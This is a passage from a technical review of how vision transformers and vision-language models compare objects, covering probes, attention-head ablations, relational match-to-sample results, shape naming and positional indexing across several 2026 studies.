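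For a ViT, the closest equivalent to the test with single items is to train probes for shape and colour on familiar combinations and apply them to new ones. If the probes correctly identify "blue" and "star" for both objects but the model still classifies two blue stars as different, the error more likely comes from its later layers. If the probes get the shape or colour wrong, the error probably comes from the early layers. Swapping the properties would then show whether the model's answer depends on them.

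The table below lists what to check for each pattern of results. The percentages under "Remedy tried" are for new combinations unless otherwise noted.

| Observed sign | Likely faulty stage | Check to run | Remedy tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and swaps work for familiar combinations but not for new ones | Perceptual | Train the probes and swaps on some combinations and test them on others | Disentanglement loss, from scratch: discrimination rises from 76.0% to 86.1% |
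| Probes and swaps work for new combinations, but the answers are wrong | Relational | Look for a within-pair attention peak and replace the output of those heads with its average | Within-pair loss, from scratch: discrimination rises from about 76% to 87.5% |
| Errors fall mostly on pairs that share a colour | Perceptual if probes can't read shape, relational if they can | Score mismatches in shape, colour and both separately | Fine-tuning CLIP on plain grey shapes: errors on pairs that differ only in shape fall from 89% to 2% |
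| Accuracy is equally low on training images, familiar combinations and new ones | Unclear, as the model may not have learned the task | Train for longer or use NormSoftmax | Pipeline loss, from scratch: discrimination rises from 76.0% to 92.3% |
| Discrimination is above chance, but RMTS stays at chance even on training images | Either or both, or slow learning | Probe for the judgment on each pair, then train for longer or use NormSoftmax | Both losses, from scratch: RMTS rises from 50.0% to 77.4% |
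| Attention shows two stages, but accuracy on realistic scenes is at chance | Unclear, as the decision threshold may be wrong | Calculate the AUC, then test grouping and probe for the objects' properties | None on the same model; a CLIP-pretrained model scores 93.9% on the scenes |

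## Looking for the same stages in vision-language models

In the 2024 experiments, both objects were in one image, so the vision transformer could compare them itself. A vision-language model (VLM), which combines an image encoder, usually a ViT, with a language model, often has to compare objects in separate images. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stateful Visual Encoders for Vision-Language Models* that the encoders of open-weight VLMs (those whose weights anyone can download) process each image separately. No attention head in the encoder can link a red circle in the first image to a red circle in the second, so the comparison has to happen inside the language model. Zhang confirmed that changing the first image did not change the encoder's output for the second in Qwen3-VL-8B.

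Attention in the language model also runs in only one direction, so tokens of the second image can attend to the first image, but not the other way round.

Wang and colleagues tried moving the comparison earlier by adding layers to the encoder that let each image attend to the previous one. The model had to work out distances and areas from red dots in separate images. Its average error fell from 0.0115 to 0.0072, but a control model with the same extra layers and no access to the previous image reached 0.0077. Most of the improvement came from the extra layers and training, so encoding images separately may not be much of a handicap on these tasks.

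### A choice between objects and relations

Minegishi and colleagues gave VLMs a matching task in which matching by the objects' appearance and matching by the relation between them give different answers. Suppose the first sample image shows three blue circles sized small, large, small, and the second shows three red triangles with the same size pattern. Both samples are labeled "XXX" in the prompt, and the VLM must choose which of two further images is also an XXX. One candidate, the relational match, shows three green squares sized small, large, small. The other, the object match, reuses a blue circle and red triangles from the samples but breaks the size pattern.

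In the 2024 version of relational match-to-sample (RMTS), no answer was tied to familiar objects. In Minegishi and colleagues' version, a model that matches by appearance will consistently choose the object match. They ran every trial with the candidates in both orders, so a model that always answers "Image A" chooses the relational match exactly half the time.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relational match every time. Two smaller models chose the object match more often. GPT-5.4-mini chose the relational match in 32 per cent of trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43 per cent. With prompts to reason step by step, these rates rose to 83 per cent and almost 100 per cent, respectively.

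The strongest models score close to the maximum on this task, so it can't reveal differences between them. A harder version uses samples that have only the number of objects in common. If the samples are three red squares and three blue triangles, the relational match might be three green circles and the object match five red squares. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relational match in 99 per cent of these trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 82.5 per cent.

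### From similar objects to similar relations

Minegishi and colleagues studied how the open-weight models represent the four images by taking the vector of each image's last token at every layer of the language model. They measured the similarity of each pair of vectors and correlated the six similarities with two ideal patterns. The samples resemble the relational match in the relational pattern and the object match in the object pattern. The last two columns of the table show invented similarities for an early and a late layer.

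| Pair of images | Relational pattern | Object pattern | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two samples | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each sample and the relational match | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Each sample and the object match | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The two candidates | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each of the two middle rows represents two pairs. The early layer correlates at 0.95 with the object pattern and −0.72 with the relational pattern, and the late layer has the opposite scores.

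The researchers found this reversal in two of the three Qwen3.5 models they plotted. The relational score overtook the object score about 45 per cent of the way through the layers in the model with 4 billion parameters (4B), and about 30 per cent of the way through in the 9B model. It never did so in the 0.8B model, which chose the relational match in 50 per cent of trials, compared with 77 per cent for the 4B model and 89 per cent for the 9B model.

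The two scores are not independent, because their ideal patterns have a correlation of −0.5. A perfect object score therefore means a relational score of −0.5. In any one trial, the scores cross exactly where the samples are, on average, equally similar to both candidates. The crossover is therefore good evidence that the grouping changes with depth, but it doesn't show that two separate mechanisms produce the two groupings.

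All four images come before the question in the prompt, and tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the image vectors can't depend on the question. The models therefore group images by their relation before they have any instruction to look for one.

### Competing heads and a route through words

To find the heads that influence the choice, Minegishi and colleagues compared two versions of a trial in Gemma-4-26B, one with the relational match as Image A and the other with it as Image B. They copied one head's output at the answer position from the second version into the first and measured how far the model's preference moved from A to B. Most heads had little effect. The strongest head supporting the relational match was in layer 28, near the end of the network, and the strongest supporting the object match was in layer 12.

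They then set the outputs of the strongest relational heads to zero. The table shows how often the model still chose the relational match, out of 60 judgements per condition.

| How the model answers | No heads silenced | Top relational head silenced | Top three silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 100% | 86.7% | 50% |
| After reasoning step by step | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Minegishi and colleagues conclude that an object circuit and a relational circuit compete to determine a model's direct answers, but that the model finds the relational match in a different way when it reasons step by step. It can then write down the pattern, such as "three identical shapes", and compare that description with each candidate.

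The ablation is weaker evidence for competition than for the importance of these heads. If object matching determined the answers once the relational heads were ablated, the rate should have fallen well below 50 per cent. Instead it was exactly 50 per cent, the score a model would get by always giving the same letter. The heads might therefore help to turn a choice into the letter A or B, and the copying experiment can't rule this out because its two versions differ in which letter is correct. Counting how often the ablated model answered "A" would be a simple check.

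But these heads probably do more than choose letters. Silencing them also lowered accuracy more than silencing random heads did on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the model answers by writing out a grid of numbers. An experimenter could separate the two roles by silencing the same heads while the model answers a multiple-choice question that involves no relation, such as which image contains a red circle.

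The models' behaviour better supports competition. InternVL3-14B chose the relational match in 10 per cent of trials with two objects per image, but in 83 per cent with 20. Adding objects makes the shared pattern more obvious and each object less distinctive. In most of the models tested, it also strengthened the internal grouping by relation.

### Where comparisons between images fail

Zhang studied a task closer to same–different judgment. The first image contains four shapes, one labelled "Ref", and the second contains the same four shapes in new positions, labelled A to D. The model has to identify which of these is the copy of Ref. Guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy. All four options have a copy in the first image, so the model can't succeed by choosing the only shape that appeared there. In the main version, the shapes are "squiggles", random closed curves without names.

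Two other tasks use photographs. In one, the model has to find the same point in another view of a scene. In the other, which Zhang calls semantic correspondence, it has to find the corresponding part of a different object, such as the pedal of another bicycle.

The results for Qwen3-VL-8B point to different faults in different tasks:

| Measure | Exact copies | Same point in another view | Corresponding part |
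|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 41% | 77% | 44% |
| Probe at the answer position | 64% | 80% | 43% |
| Readout from the relevant image regions | 100% | about 86% | about 60% |
| Attention to Ref, correct option relative to wrong ones | 10.4 times | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |
| Accuracy lost when the comparison is disrupted | 17 points | 32 points | 2 points |

With exact copies, the probe can often recover the right answer from the position just before the model writes its own, yet the model gets many of these questions wrong. The gap was still 21 points after Zhang corrected for the model's preferences for certain letters, so those preferences don't explain it. In the RMTS experiments, a probe could still read the judgment on a pair after editing that judgment had stopped working, probably because the model had already used the information. That explanation doesn't fit here, since the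 model's answers are often wrong.

Zhang also edited the vector at the answer position. Removing the information the probe used, or making it up to four times stronger, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. So the output doesn't depend on the probe's directions at that layer, but the model may represent the comparison in other directions too. The same edits had no effect on the task with two views of a scene, where the model is usually right. Even pushing the vector directly towards a particular letter changed only about 3 per cent of the model's answers about squiggles, so that layer has limited influence.

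For corresponding parts, the failure seems to occur earlier. The readout shows that the image regions contain information that hasn't reached the answer position, where the probe does no better than the model.

### The heads that compare the images

To find where the comparison takes place, Zhang looked for heads in which each option attends strongly to its own copy in the first image. Zhang found 32 such heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, in layers 1 to 24, and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B. They do the same job across two images that heads with strong within-pair attention appear to do inside a ViT.

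In one example with squiggles, 53 per cent of the correct option's attention to the first image went to Ref. For a wrong option, 6 per cent went to Ref and 55 per cent to its own copy. For corresponding parts, the correct option attended to Ref only slightly more than the wrong ones did, partly because all of them attended to the visible label.

Zhang then disrupted these comparison heads by spreading their attention evenly over the first image while keeping the total the same. This kind of test is still missing for the 2024 ViTs. Accuracy fell by 17 points on exact copies and by 32 points on two views of a scene, while disrupting control sets of other heads lowered it by at most 3.6 points. On corresponding parts, disrupting the comparison heads made little difference, so the model's correct answers there must depend mostly on something other than these heads.

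If these heads compare corresponding parts poorly, training them should improve accuracy. Zhang adjusted only their queries and keys, about 0.02 per cent of the model's parameters, using 2,000 examples. Accuracy rose from 43.0 to 71.2 per cent in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 35.4 to 60.5 per cent in InternVL3.5-8B.

Most of this gain doesn't depend on the choice of heads. Training random heads in the same layers gave 67.7 and 58.4 per cent, 3.6 and 2.1 points less. Training attention in every layer, with a similar number of adjustable parameters, gave 79.2 and 72.8 per cent.

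Transplanting attention patterns gives better evidence that the comparison heads matter. Zhang took these heads' patterns from the Qwen model in which every layer had been trainable and inserted them into the original model. This alone recovered 35 to 51 per cent of the gain from training, depending on the training run, whereas transplants from random heads recovered almost nothing. But putting the original patterns back into the trained model removed only 13 to 17 per cent of its gain, so the trained model can evidently compensate in other ways.

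### Does the model need a name for what it compares?

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, propose that when a VLM can name a shape in both images, such as "star", it matches the names instead of comparing the shapes visually. In their version of the shape task, Qwen3-VL-8B was 99.7 per cent accurate on common shapes and 57.1 per cent on squiggles. Step-by-step reasoning lowered its accuracy on squiggles to 37.7 per cent, apparently because the model invented misleading descriptions.

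They looked for these names inside the models with the logit lens, which converts a token's vector at any layer into the word it most resembles. In Gemma-3-12B, a token from a star gave unrelated words until about layer 30, then "triangle" and "pointed", and finally "star" at about layer 34.

The researchers also taught two smaller models names for the squiggles. The training used single images, so the models got no practice comparing across images. In another version, the researchers trained the models directly on matching squiggles, without names.

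| Training | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings as names | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Names of ordinary objects | 86.0% | 50.5% |
| Direct practice on other squiggles | 98.7% | 98.7% |

Names clearly help, but the models can learn to do without them. After being trained directly on squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B also matched small mazes with 99 per cent accuracy, although it had never trained on mazes. The comparison it learned therefore works for some unfamiliar shapes, but accuracy fell to 62.8 per cent on the most complex mazes.

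The dispute with Zhang is about why models fail to use information they already have. Shahgir and colleagues found a larger gap between a readout's accuracy and the model's for squiggles than for common shapes, and attributed this to the squiggles' lack of names. But their readout compares regions marked by the experimenters, while the model has to find those regions itself. When the objects are exact copies, such a readout can succeed by detecting identical pixels. Zhang's probe reads only the answer position. The gap between its accuracy and Qwen3-VL-8B's differed by only 1.8 points with and without names. Names improved both the probe's accuracy and the model's.

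Zhang's measure is fairer for locating the fault, but it isn't conclusive. In Zhang's version, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 63 per cent of questions about common shapes correctly, compared with 99.7 per cent in the earlier study. The two studies used different answer formats and sets of shapes. In the earlier study, no gap remained once the shapes had names.

The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-2B, also fits the naming account better. After correction for letter preferences, it had a 6-point gap for squiggles and none for common shapes. Running Zhang's probe on the questions and answer format of Shahgir and colleagues would show how much of the disagreement comes from the setup.

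### Position as an index for objects

A model that compares several objects must also track which features belong to which object. *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studied this with unfinished captions. Given an image of three shapes and the text "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a", the model should continue with "green triangle".

The researchers found three steps in the language model of Qwen2-VL. Heads, mainly in layers 12 to 16, find the positions of the objects already mentioned. Heads in layers 18 and 19 select the position of the remaining object, and heads in layers 20 to 27 use that position to retrieve its colour and shape. They found evidence of the same sequence in seven VLMs. Position serves as an index to objects here, much as it helps separate them inside image encoders.

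An earlier version of the study, by Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), tested whether this index depends on the object. Each image had four objects in a grid. The researchers averaged the difference between the keys at two positions over many images, then used this difference to exchange the positions in the keys of a new image:

$$K'_A = K_A + D, \qquad K'_B = K_B - D, \qquad D = \text{average of } (K_B - K_A).$$

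If a red square is at position A and a blue circle at position B, the edited model should answer "blue" when asked for the colour of the square. The edit had the intended effect in 93 to 99 per cent of cases when applied to the layers that retrieve features. Since $D$ is an average over images with different objects, the index can't depend much on what the objects look like.

The index was weaker when objects shared features. In a 4 by 4 grid, the model described the missing object correctly in 79 per cent of trials with distinct objects and 59 per cent with similar ones. Replacing the weak index with the average index from the distinct-object trials raised accuracy for similar objects to 70 per cent. This could matter for same–different judgment, because matching objects share all their features, but the study didn't test comparison.

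### How far the two-stage account extends

The general order is similar in ViTs and VLMs, since both represent objects before they compare them. The early object grouping that Minegishi and colleagues found shows that images containing the same objects have similar vectors. It isn't the perceptual stage of the 2024 experiments, because it doesn't show whether shape and colour are separate or whether attention stays within each object. The encoder may already have done much of the perceptual stage's work before it passes its output to the language model. This would also explain why some of Zhang's comparison heads are in the first layers of the language model, which are late in the VLM as a whole.

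In the 2024 account, the relational stage depends on the perceptual stage. In the VLMs, object matching alone can also produce an answer, and names or written reasoning can replace a visual comparison. A high score is therefore even harder to interpret in a VLM than in a ViT. A test of visual comparison would need to use shapes without names and ask for answers without written reasoning.

VLMs can also fail at a third point, the readout, where the model turns the result of a comparison into an answer. Such a failure is less likely in the 2024 ViTs, because fine-tuning trained their final classifier to answer "same" or "different". A VLM has to express the result through a language model built for many other purposes.

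Two other studies support looking for faults after perception. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) examined two VLMs and three visual attributes, and found that using the encoded information was the main bottleneck. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) found that four models could make simple visual judgments but had trouble combining them. That resembles the last step of RMTS, where a model must combine its judgments on two pairs.

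None of these studies gave a VLM the 2024 discrimination task. An experimenter could show the same two coloured shapes either in one image or in two, and train a probe on the encoder's output for the single image. If the probe could distinguish matching from mismatched pairs of shapes it had not been trained on, the encoder would already have compared them. With two images, the language model would have to make the comparison, so the experiment would show whether putting the objects in separate images shifts the relational stage from the encoder to the language model.
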